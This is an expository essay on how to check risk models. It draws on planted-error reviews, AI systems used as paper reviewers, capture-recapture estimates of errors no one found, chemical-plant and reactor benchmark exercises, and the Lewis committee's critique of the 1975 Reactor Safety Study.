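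According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers in the training trial spent a little under two hours on each paper. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that reviewers will catch most major errors, particularly errors about a study's context. In two hours, reviewers would presumably catch a smaller share of the errors in a risk model with thousands of accident sequences than they did in a medical paper.

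### Spreadsheets, alone and in teams

Inspecting a spreadsheet is closer to verifying a risk model, because the inspectors can see the formulas. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 information systems students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. The students inspected it first alone, then again in twenty teams of three. Students working alone caught 63% of the errors on average, and teams caught 83%.

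After meeting, the teams reported no errors that a member had not already caught, and one team left out an error that a member had found earlier. The students in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) never met. The researchers combined the individual results of every possible group of three, and on average a group had caught 81% of the errors.

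If each student catches 63% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, a team of three should catch 1 − 0.37³, or 95%. Panko's teams caught only 83%. One likely reason is that some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose every student has a 95% chance of catching each of four errors and a 31% chance of catching each of the other four. The average is still 63%, but a team of three would catch about 84% on average.

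Experiments on computer programs show the same pattern, with lower detection rates. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes one by Johnson and Tjahjono in which individuals caught 23% of the planted errors and teams of three caught 44%. Teams would have caught 54% if their members' misses had been unrelated. The best team caught 63%. Panko also describes a spreadsheet experiment by Galletta and colleagues, in which qualified accountants caught slightly more errors than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones.

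For errors that one person can see, these results favour several separate readings over a long meeting. Meetings may still be useful for a risk model that spans several fields. Panko's students had similar training, so they had little separate knowledge to combine, but the water company's engineer and economist could have found the mismatch between their figures by talking to each other.

### One test on an AI risk model

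Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI tried a planted-error test while developing their method for modelling AI-assisted crime. They sent a cybersecurity expert a scenario in which criminals break into a small or medium-sized company's network, copy its files and encrypt them for ransom, and asked him to review its twelve probabilities. They had replaced three of these with false values and rewritten the reasons to match. They told him that the scenario might contain falsified values but gave no further details.

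| Step in the attack | Original best guess and range | False version | Reviewer's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running hostile code on the company's computers | 50% (20–90%) | 85% (60–95%) | "Probably a little high"; suggested 60% (40–80%) |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 90% (50–98%) | Also felt "a little high" |
| Collecting files to use for extortion | 90% (75–95%) | 25% (10–40%) | Not a significant obstacle for the attackers |

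The reviewer challenged all three false values. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risks, but three successes by one person are weak evidence. A reviewer who catches only half of all false values would catch all three one time in eight. This reviewer also knew he might be looking for planted errors, unlike the reviewers of most risk models.

The published log contains only his comments on the three altered estimates, so it doesn't show how many of the nine genuine ones he also disputed. That number matters because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every altered estimate. Someone who picked six of the twelve estimates at random would include all three altered ones about 9% of the time.

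His objections also differed in strength. He clearly rejected the idea that collecting files would be difficult. He called the figure for administrator rights "a little high", which could mean that he would have preferred 85%, closer to the false value than to the original 70%. His comment therefore doesn't establish that his belief was closer to the original at this step, though Murray and colleagues say it was at every step.

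The test does show the value of examining the steps one by one. Multiplying the best guesses gives 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.32, for the original three and 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.19, for the false three. Because two of the false values were higher than the originals and the third was lower, the combined probability fell by only about 40%, even though the third was too low by a factor of 3.6. Someone who looked only at the final answer could easily have missed the changes.

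All three false values were parameters in the reviewer's own field. Murray and colleagues did not change the structure of the risk model, so the test does not show whether he would have noticed a missing step or an extra one that counted the same failure twice. It also did not test the interfaces, such as whether the specialist who counts attacks and the one who estimates their chance of success mean the same thing by "attack".

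One of the reviewer's comments points to a possible structural fault of a kind that a tester could plant. He wrote that if anything detected or blocked the attackers, it would be when they tried to run code or gain administrator rights. If the same alert security team is likely to stop them at both steps, the two probabilities are linked, and multiplying them as if they were independent understates the attackers' chance of success.

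To test whether catching structural faults requires reviewers from several disciplines, the tester would give the same altered risk model to two panels of equal size, one from a single field and one mixed. Neither SaferAI's test nor the BMJ and spreadsheet experiments compared such panels. They support using more than one reviewer, but evidence for using reviewers from different fields has to come from elsewhere.

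### AI systems as reviewers

AI reviewers are cheap enough for researchers to run many of them on the same papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and compared eleven AI set-ups. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the eleven caught 93. Litvak ran them between March and June 2026, so newer models would probably do better.

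Two other benchmarks from 2026 give similar results for the best systems. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 24 papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. The best system, which ran GPT-5.5 inside a program that reads a paper passage by passage, caught 72% of the planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The top scores were 71% in astrophysics, by their own system, Skepthical, and 81% in machine learning, by GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions.

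The choice of AI model greatly affects how many errors are caught. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the astrophysics errors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. More detailed instructions also helped. Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, caught 29% with the short request, 53% with a longer prompt that listed the four kinds of error to look for, and 61% with full instructions on how to check for each. The BMJ got a much smaller gain from training its human reviewers.

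Required checks also worked better than optional ones. Claude Code could download each article's cited papers but never did so in the astrophysics runs, and it caught at most 27% of the errors planted in descriptions of cited work. Skepthical has to retrieve the cited papers, and it caught 47%. The advantage disappeared in machine learning, where the AI models seemed to have learned the literature already. A rule that someone must open the original source may therefore help more when a risk model takes its parameters from an obscure field.

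These detection rates are more than double those of the BMJ's reviewers, but the comparison is not fair because the papers and errors were different. AI systems also helped to write the planted errors in all three benchmarks, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may notice such errors most easily. *Tampered ML* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks with inserted errors from SPOT, a collection of real errors in published papers that were later corrected or retracted. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports a test on 29 of the SPOT errors, all in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone found more than half. This is strong evidence of ability in mathematics, but weak evidence of ability to find errors that lie between fields.

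AI reviewers also raise false alarms. GPT-5.5's best run in Litvak's test produced 512 comments on ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many of the extra comments were right. Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false comments by running the AI reviewers on clean copies. For most systems, fewer than 10% of comments were clearly false. Comments on mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these comments were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. An engineer using AI to review a risk model's equations would have to work through many mistaken objections.

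The errors that AI systems miss probably matter more for risk models than the systems' average score. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and data exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Panko made a similar point in 2007 about software that scans spreadsheets for errors. If a company has ten important costs and the builder forgets one, the remaining formulas contain nothing for the software to flag. The water company's missing branch for an employee with a grudge is also an omission.

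People and AI systems also tend to notice different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI comments on 70 machine-learning papers. On average per paper, both commented on about 7 of the same paragraphs, people alone raised about 9 further points, and AI systems alone raised about 15. People wrote 39% of the comments overall but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as comments on its novelty. These results suggest that AI systems could do the detailed checking, leaving people more time to question the overall design.

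It is less clear that people do better work when they use AI. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce the results of published social-science articles. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some let it do the work with as little guidance as possible. The human-only teams found significantly more major errors than either of the other groups. AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led ones.

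The journal version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), also found no measurable advantage for AI-assisted teams over human-only teams. AI-led teams reproduced 37% of the results. The first version appeared in early 2025, so the AI was much weaker than the systems in the 2026 benchmarks, and repeating the experiment could give a different result. But the benchmarks tested AI systems on their own, so they don't show whether a person who has an AI system's list of errors will search less carefully for other errors.

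### Estimating what everyone missed

Reviewers of a real risk model have no list of planted errors to check their findings against, so they can only estimate how many errors remain. One way is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and another, working separately, finds 10, with 6 errors on both lists. The first reviewer therefore caught 6 of the second reviewer's 10 errors, or 60%. If the first reviewer also caught 60% of all the errors, the total is 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20. In general:

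estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ errors in common = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The two lists contain 16 different errors, so about 4 remain unfound. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of five would have given an estimated total of 24, and an overlap of four, 30.

The formula assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other. Suppose both reviewers are process engineers, and the risk model also contains ten interface errors that neither could recognise. Their lists and the estimate of 20 would not change, but the true total would be 30, so 14 errors would remain instead of the 4 they expected.

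Planted errors can be used to test the method because the true total is known. Zubeldia and colleagues used a correlation to measure how much pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in the astrophysics errors they caught. The correlation is 0 if two reviewers agree only as often as their separate detection rates would imply, and 1 if they catch exactly the same errors. For Skepthical and Claude Code with full instructions, it was about 0.04 for citation errors and 0.27 for all errors combined. The overlaps in this table follow from those correlations and the two detection rates.

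| | Citation errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 45 | 177 |
| Found by Skepthical | 21 | 125 |
| Found by Claude Code | 12 | 108 |
| Found by both | 6 | 87 |
| Capture-recapture estimate of the total | 42 | 155 |
| Estimated number still unfound | 15 | 9 |
| True number still unfound | 18 | 31 |

For citation errors, the two systems' misses were almost unrelated, and the estimate of unfound errors was close to the true number. Across all errors, a fairly weak correlation between the systems' misses was enough to make the estimate less than a third of the true number. This happened partly because citation errors were harder than the others for both systems to find. Estimating each type of error separately would remove that part of the problem, but each estimate would be based on fewer errors.

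Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues ran six AI models in the same reviewing program, and each caught between 33% and 72% of the errors. If their misses had been unrelated, together they would have caught about 99%, but they caught 83%. Some of the shortfall may come from the test, because a manual check of 40 planted errors found two that were not errors and five that were ambiguous. Even so, an editor who treated the six reviews as independent would have been much too confident in them.

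The method can also overestimate the number of errors when reviewers come from different fields. If a toxicologist and a programmer each find six errors in their own parts of a risk model, their lists may not overlap at all, and the formula then divides by zero. A small overlap could mean that many errors remain or only that the two reviewers looked in different places. Capture-recapture therefore works best when both reviewers examine the same parts for the same kinds of error.

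Another option is to plant errors in the risk model before the review and remove them afterwards. If reviewers catch 8 of 10 planted errors and also report 16 real ones, the real total is about 20, provided the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. Litvak suggests a version of this for scientific papers that divides the number of errors found of each type by the detection rate for that type. If reviewers catch 10% of one type, each error they find counts as ten. But he points out that the correction fails for a type that no reviewer ever catches, because it has no found errors to scale up.

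## Separate teams modelling the same system

Comparing risk models that separate teams have built of the same plant may reveal an error that every reviewer missed. If two teams give different frequencies for the same accident, at least one of them is wrong. The gap also sets a minimum size for the error. If the highest estimate is 100 times the lowest, at least one team must be wrong by a factor of ten or more, whatever the true frequency is.

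### Reactor studies in the 1980s

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised several such comparisons, which it called benchmark exercises, to find out how uncertain PRAs were. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four of them, on the reliability of safety systems, common-cause failures, human error, and whole accident sequences. In the common-cause exercise, ten teams analysed the auxiliary water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany, according to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987). Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human error exercise, described in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988).

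*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes an early exercise in which separate teams estimated the reliability of the same system. Each team put an error range around its answer, but these ranges were significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' best estimates. A Monte Carlo simulation uses the fault tree and definition of failure its builders chose, and another competent team may choose both differently. Someone reviewing only one of these studies would have seen a plausible range and had little reason to think it too narrow.

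### Seven teams at an ammonia store

Between 1998 and 2001 the Centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory ran a similar exercise called ASSURANCE. Seven teams from six European countries, including consultants, a regulator and a university, assessed a chemical plant that stores ammonia for a fertiliser factory. The teams received the same documents, visited the plant together once and saw the answers to one another's questions.

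In the first stage, the teams listed what could go wrong. All of them found the most important accidents, even though their methods were quite different. But terms such as "catastrophic event" and "likely event" meant different things to different teams.

The frequency estimates were much further apart. Six teams estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen. For the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks, the estimates ranged from one failure in 270 years to one in nearly seven million years. The organisers then fixed some of the inputs, such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries a year, and the teams recalculated.

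| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | With common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe breaks near a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Truck unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Most of the disagreement about the 10-inch pipe was a matter of scope. One team assumed 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year, with one break per 10 million metres of pipe per year of use. Another assumed 900 metres in use all year and twice that failure rate:

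100 × 10⁻⁷ × 20/8,760 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸ breaks per year

900 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴ breaks per year

The answers differ by a factor of about 8,000, and the failure rates account for only a factor of two. A pipe specialist reviewing either study would probably have found nothing wrong with its failure rate. Lauridsen and colleagues blame part of the confusion on the list of accidents, which the organisers had borrowed from the one team that did not calculate frequencies and so had no need to specify the length of pipe. They regard this part of the spread as a shortcoming of the exercise, because analysts who worked more closely with plant staff could have established the length.

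Common inputs barely narrowed the gap for the truck unloading arm. One team had split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Failure records existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic and note that without it the spread would fall to the one or two orders of magnitude they report elsewhere. But the result is not necessarily wrong just because it differed from the other five. Trucks can drive off while still connected, and a team that relies on records of broken arms may leave that out.

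The claim about one or two orders of magnitude also understates some of the gaps. Their own figures show wider ones for the ship's unloading arm, the ship's tank and the truck's tank. The gap for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate from 7 in a billion per year to 5 in a million.

The six teams agreed more on the order of the accidents than on their frequencies. Most ranked the ship's unloading arm as the most likely to fail and the truck's tank at or near the bottom. The seventh team, which counted how many independent failures each accident would require, nearly reversed this order. It counted four for the ship's arm and only one or two for the truck's tank. Its method ignored the strength of each barrier, so a thick steel wall counted the same as a flimsy valve. Checking the count would not have revealed this flaw in the method.

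Estimates of the harm varied too. For a ruptured ship's tank, the distance at which the gas could still kill about 1% of people exposed for half an hour ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. The estimates differed because the science was unsettled on how much ammonia spilled on the sea evaporates rather than dissolves, and the teams' figures for this ran from 8% to 60%. For the big refrigerated tank, the estimates differed mainly because the teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed the whole tank vanished and released its contents at once. Others assumed the inner steel tank broke inside an intact concrete wall, and one assumed 40% of the roof gave way.

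The link between two calculations added to the differences between the teams' results. Ammonia escapes at a rate that changes over time, but the calculation of how the cloud disperses needed a constant rate. The analysts had to choose between an average, a maximum, a minimum and some corrected average. Some computer packages made this choice automatically, which makes it easy to overlook.

A planner who wanted to keep homes out of the area where the yearly risk of death exceeds 1 in 100,000 would have drawn a circle with a radius of 125 metres using one team's results and 1,310 metres using another's. Despite this spread, all the teams that calculated the risk to the surrounding population agreed that it exceeded the Dutch limit, because the organisers had invented a crowded neighbourhood that put the risk far above it.

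Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty, above the failure data and the physics. They found that the physics was well understood, with a few exceptions, and that much of the spread came from the analysts' choices about scope, sources and simplifications.

### One dataset, 146 teams

The ammonia plant study had only seven teams, and its task left them many choices. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025) gave 146 teams the same data and a much narrower question. The teams estimated how much a US programme for immigrants who had arrived as children changed their chance of working full-time. They worked first with few restrictions, then with a prescribed comparison group, and finally with data that the organisers had already cleaned.

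| Round | Range of the middle half of estimates | Range of the middle half of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Few restrictions | 3.1 percentage points | 295,187 |
| Prescribed comparison | 4.0 percentage points | 29,144 |
| Prescribed comparison and cleaned data | 2.4 percentage points | About 0 |

The estimates spread out in the second round largely because some teams did not follow the instructions. The final narrowing was not statistically significant, so the evidence that data cleaning drives the disagreement is suggestive at best. The sample sizes are clearer evidence, because they differed widely even among teams that started from the same files and wanted to study the same people.

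The organisers also randomly assigned some teams to review each other's work between rounds and let them revise their own afterwards. Huntington-Klein and colleagues found that this had no effect on the estimates, probably because each team's choices were defensible on their own and gave reviewers nothing to object to.

Studies like this might exaggerate the problem if their organisers pick questions on which analysts are known to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by drawing 100 published studies at random from several fields and giving each to at least five analysts. About 74% of the 504 reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. All the analysts upheld the original claim in only 34 of the 100 studies. Analysts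 who rated themselves more expert were no more likely to agree with the original. The analysts had read the published study, however, and may have leaned towards its methods.

Exercises on this scale take a lot of labour. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) estimates that a finance study with 164 teams took roughly 27 person-years, or about two months per team. AI systems can now do much of this work, and they also disagree. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts given the same data and hypothesis often reached opposite conclusions. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), only one analyst spotted the problem in 41 of 55 affected findings, which supports using several. But experts who examined five of the flagged cases judged that the alternative analysis was probably worse than the original in two, and only slightly qualified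 the conclusions in the other three.

### When the models agree

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined predictions from dozens of research groups into one forecast every week. Its combined forecast of deaths was more consistently accurate than any single group's. Its forecasts of cases did badly when infections surged, as they did with the Omicron variant in late 2021. The groups relied on much the same case reports and could not foresee a new variant, so averaging their forecasts did not help. Everyone could see the mistake within weeks, but teams that agree about a rare disaster may never find out that they are wrong.

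The best-known test of whether people working separately make independent mistakes is a software experiment. Engineers had proposed writing several versions of a critical program and combining their outputs by vote, on the assumption that the versions would rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide whether radar signals showed an incoming missile. The students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

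Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. If their failures had been unrelated, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, but this happened 1,255 times. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a particular program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them too. By chance, those two programs would be expected to fail together less than once.

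Some of the shared faults came from simple gaps in understanding. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, several students tested whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees, a mistake the specification did not cause.

Knight and Leveson answer the objection that students are not professionals by pointing out that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. They accept that one small program cannot settle the matter for all software. Some supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment more broadly, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it.

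In the same data, a second program was still well worth having. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs and a pair failed together on about 13, so the second program removed about 98% of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 36 times lower, at fewer than one.

For a risk model, the loss can be larger. Suppose the water company hires a second team to model its chemical overdose, and each team has a 20% chance of making a serious structural error. Suppose also that two flawed models would give the same wrong answer, for example because both teams overlooked the skilled crews. If the errors are independent, both models are flawed 4% of the time and both are sound 64% of the time. When the two agree, the chance that they are wrong is:

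0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.64) ≈ 6%

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both models are flawed 12% of the time and both are sound 72% of the time:

0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.72) ≈ 14%

The agreement has reduced the company's doubt from 20% to 14%, when it might have hoped for 6%. Adding more teams does not solve this. If the errors in equally good estimates all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, averaging ten estimates reduces error about as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones, and averaging any number of them never reduces it more than averaging two independent ones would.

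In the first round of the ammonia exercise, two teams gave exactly the same frequency for a failure of the ship's unloading arm, 4.8 in 10,000 per year. Both had multiplied eight ship visits by a failure rate of 6 in 100,000 per visit. If they took the rate from the same reference book, the match confirms their arithmetic but not the rate. Results from analysts who share a dataset aren't independent either, and *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) warns against pooling them as if they came from separate studies.

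The correlation between teams' errors can seldom be measured when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. For risk models, too, someone has to judge the correlation from what the teams share, such as training, data and the experts they consulted. Proposals to keep several AI risk models face this difficulty if the same few specialists supply the numbers for all of them.

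### What a second model adds to a review

A second model is most useful for exposing choices that a team made without noticing. If one team models 900 metres of pipe and another models 100, reviewers can question the length even if they had no earlier reason to suspect it. A second model can also show that a team's error range is too narrow, which is difficult to see from one study.

Having separate teams model the same system cannot show which team is right. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, compare the problem to marking essays, where two examiners can agree on a grade that the essay does not deserve. They were helping to plan a study, later reported by the NRC, that compared predictions of human error with the performance of real crews in a reactor simulator in Norway. Most builders of risk models for rare disasters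 have no such simulator to test their predictions against, so someone has to examine the models and find out why they differ. The ASSURANCE organisers learned about the pipe lengths and the three meanings of "catastrophic rupture" only by reviewing the studies assumption by assumption.

Reviewing a single model is also the better way to find an error that every team would make. If seven studies all left out sabotage, comparing them would not reveal the omission. A reviewer from outside the field could find it in any one of them by asking who might want to open a valve on purpose.

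## Government risk assessments examined by outside committees

Outside committees have publicly examined three large US government risk assessments, covering nuclear reactors, biological attacks and a planned animal-disease laboratory. Each committee published a list of faults, and the teams that produced the assessments responded with arguments or revisions.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, spent years trying to calculate the risk of a reactor accident. Bartel (2016) describes the early attempts in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the NRC. A 1957 study estimated the damage from a worst-case accident but had no method for estimating its probability. A 1965 update predicted even worse damage, so the Commission hired a contractor to supply reassuring probabilities. The contractor's estimates ranged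 from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. The Commission didn't believe the estimates and never published the update. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the Commission refused and promised a new study.

Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, led that study with Saul Levine of the Commission. More than fifty people worked on it. They circulated a draft in 1974. The newly created NRC published the final version in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400.

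The team studied two reactors in detail, one of each main American type. They drew event trees forward from faults such as a broken pipe, and used fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail when needed. They kept the sequences that ended with a melted core. They then calculated how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it, and how many people would die immediately or later of cancer. The team extended the results to 100 reactors. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought this might be wrong by a factor of five. The NRC said in its press release that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

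### The physicists' study and the Lewis committee

While Rasmussen's team was finishing its work, the American Physical Society ran its own year-long study of reactor safety, chaired by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to Lewis (1975), in *Nuclear reactor safety*, the group had a dozen physicists, chemists and engineers and answered to three senior physicists, Wolfgang Panofsky, Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf. The FAS Public Interest Report's *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (1975) recorded that the group found no reason for "substantial short-range concern" about accidents. But the group concluded that a major accident would probably harm health more than people had supposed. It commented on the draft of WASH-1400 without attempting a full review, so nobody outside had yet worked through all the calculations.

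In March 1977 Congressman Morris Udall asked the NRC for a new summary of WASH-1400 because he thought the existing one gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC offered a review of the study instead and chose Lewis to lead it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) describes a group of seven that included critics of the study, defenders and newcomers. The group met twelve times in just over a year and heard testimony from NRC staff, the industry and opponents of nuclear power. They also obtained internal memos and questioned one of the study's staff about them. The members still complained that they had too little time to produce their own error range.

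The review was less independent than it could have been. Levine, who had helped to run WASH-1400 and now headed the NRC's research office, redrafted the review's charter with Lewis and helped him choose the members. One member, Robert Budnitz, took a job as Levine's deputy before the review was finished. Lewis kept him on, arguing that the balance of the whole group mattered more than any one member's position. Lewis also said that the commissioners had never tried to influence the review. Its harsh findings suggest that any bias in favour of WASH-1400 was weak.

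### Faults in the reactor calculations

The most notorious fault concerned the control rods that stop a reactor's chain reaction. The team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. One rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail with probability 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three rods, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team didn't know how often such shared causes occur, so they took the square root of the product:

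√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower figure was based on the assumption that there were no shared causes, which was the point in doubt, and nothing justified giving it as much weight as the upper one. An ordinary average of the two would have been about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher than the team's result. Lewis and colleagues would have preferred the team to give only upper and lower bounds, and to leave out a lower bound this absurd.

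By then NRC staff had a better estimate of how often the whole shutdown system would fail. Tests at a reactor in Germany had found its shutdown system inoperable, which made one failure in 659 reactor-years of experience. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average:

1/659 × 2/52 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per demand

That is four or five times WASH-1400's estimate. The square-root method was indefensible, but it distorted this result less than its critics might have expected.

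The team made another mistake in an appendix on the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry. They calculated that the fire had a 1 in 300 chance of leading to a core melt. The last four working pressure-relief valves had failed after five and a half hours, and one danger was that they might have failed earlier, when the reactor was still losing water quickly. The team assumed that the valves were equally likely to fail at any moment and had an average life of five and a half hours, which made the chance of an earlier failure 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%.

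But the valves ran on compressed air and had stopped because their shared tank was empty, so the timing depended on how often the operators had opened them. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same formula would give a car that had just covered 250 miles on a full tank of fuel a fair chance of covering 500 on the next. The formula is standard in reliability work, so a statistician checking the algebra would have passed it, and the objection had to come from someone who knew, or asked, how the valves worked.

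The team reasoned that an earthquake would melt the core only if at least two safety systems failed, which they thought very unlikely. They used the square-root method again and forgot to allow for the number of different pairs that could fail. They also treated a large earthquake as if it came from a single point on the nearest fault, when in fact a long section of the fault moves and the shaking reaches every system in the plant at once. Two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, had used other assumptions, which allowed for mistakes in design and construction, and found that earthquakes might add significantly to the risk. Lewis and colleagues did not decide who was right, but they no longer accepted that the risk from earthquakes was negligible.

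Some of the faults needed no special knowledge. Critics of the draft had worried about radioactive groundwater, and the team replied that strontium-90 seeping into a small river would stay well below the legal limit for drinking water. Lewis and colleagues checked this with WASH-1400's own figures. The leak was at least 100 curies a day, and the river carried 13,000 cubic feet of water a second, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ litres a day:

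100 ÷ (3.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹ curies per litre

The limit was 0.3 × 10⁻⁹, so the river would have exceeded it tenfold. Simple arithmetic could have revealed the mistake, but it remained in a reply to reviewers.

Extending the results from two reactors to 100 added an error that the team did not estimate. For example, the boiling-water reactor they studied had an automatic pump shut-off that cut the calculated chance of a core melt tenfold in one type of accident, but many other boiling-water reactors lacked this shut-off.

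### Why the committee could not say high or low

Some faults made reactors look more dangerous. The team "smoothed" its results by adding to each category of radioactive release 10% of the probability of its neighbours, which raised the total risk for no good reason. It often used cautious values from safety regulations, and it gave operators little credit for improvising, although improvisation saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. Other faults made reactors look safer, such as the team's handling of shared causes of failure and its omission of accident sequences that nobody had thought of.

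Lewis and colleagues could not measure most of these effects, so they could not add them up. They concluded that the true probability of a core melt might be higher or lower than the team's estimate. They also found that the team's error bounds, a factor of five, were "greatly understated", but could not say what the right factor was. This was still a definite result for anyone using the study, because an estimate that could be wrong by an unknown amount in either direction can't show that reactors are safer than air travel.

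The reviewers' own training limited them too. None was a specialist in human error. The specialists they consulted thought that part of WASH-1400 was well done, but nobody had reviewed it in depth. The reviewers also described themselves as non-biologists on the question of radiation and cancer. The dispute there was whether a dose of radiation adds a fixed number of cancers or raises the existing cancer rate by a percentage. Because cancer is more common in old age, the percentage version predicts more deaths, about 1.5 times as many if the effect lasts thirty years and four times as many if it lasts for life. WASH-1400 used only the fixed-number version. Lewis and colleagues could not say which was right, but they could see that the report's range left out a view that serious scientists held.

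Some of them had a "nagging uncertainty" that an important accident sequence was missing, while others thought any omission would add little risk. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton who had already criticised the study, doubted that the method could ever show with confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could prove.

### How the study's staff had treated its critics

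Lewis and colleagues thought only a deep review by other specialists could give confidence in a study of this size, and that WASH-1400 had made such a review nearly impossible. The document was almost a foot thick and had no index. Thirty pages of the main report reappeared word for word in an appendix, and another appendix referred readers to both places. Every reviewer they knew of had struggled to follow a line of reasoning from one volume to the next.

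The replies to comments on the draft were often defensive. Several critics had asked the team to label the deaths in its summary charts as "early fatalities", since the charts left out later cancers, but the team didn't. It defended fault trees with a chart of fifty cases in which the predicted failure rate came within a factor of four of the real one. Lewis and colleagues noticed that the successes were simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate came from a single component with a known record. The chart therefore gave little evidence of whether the method could combine many components correctly. One company told Lewis's group it had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 remained in the final version, although its own breakdown seems to leave only 27.

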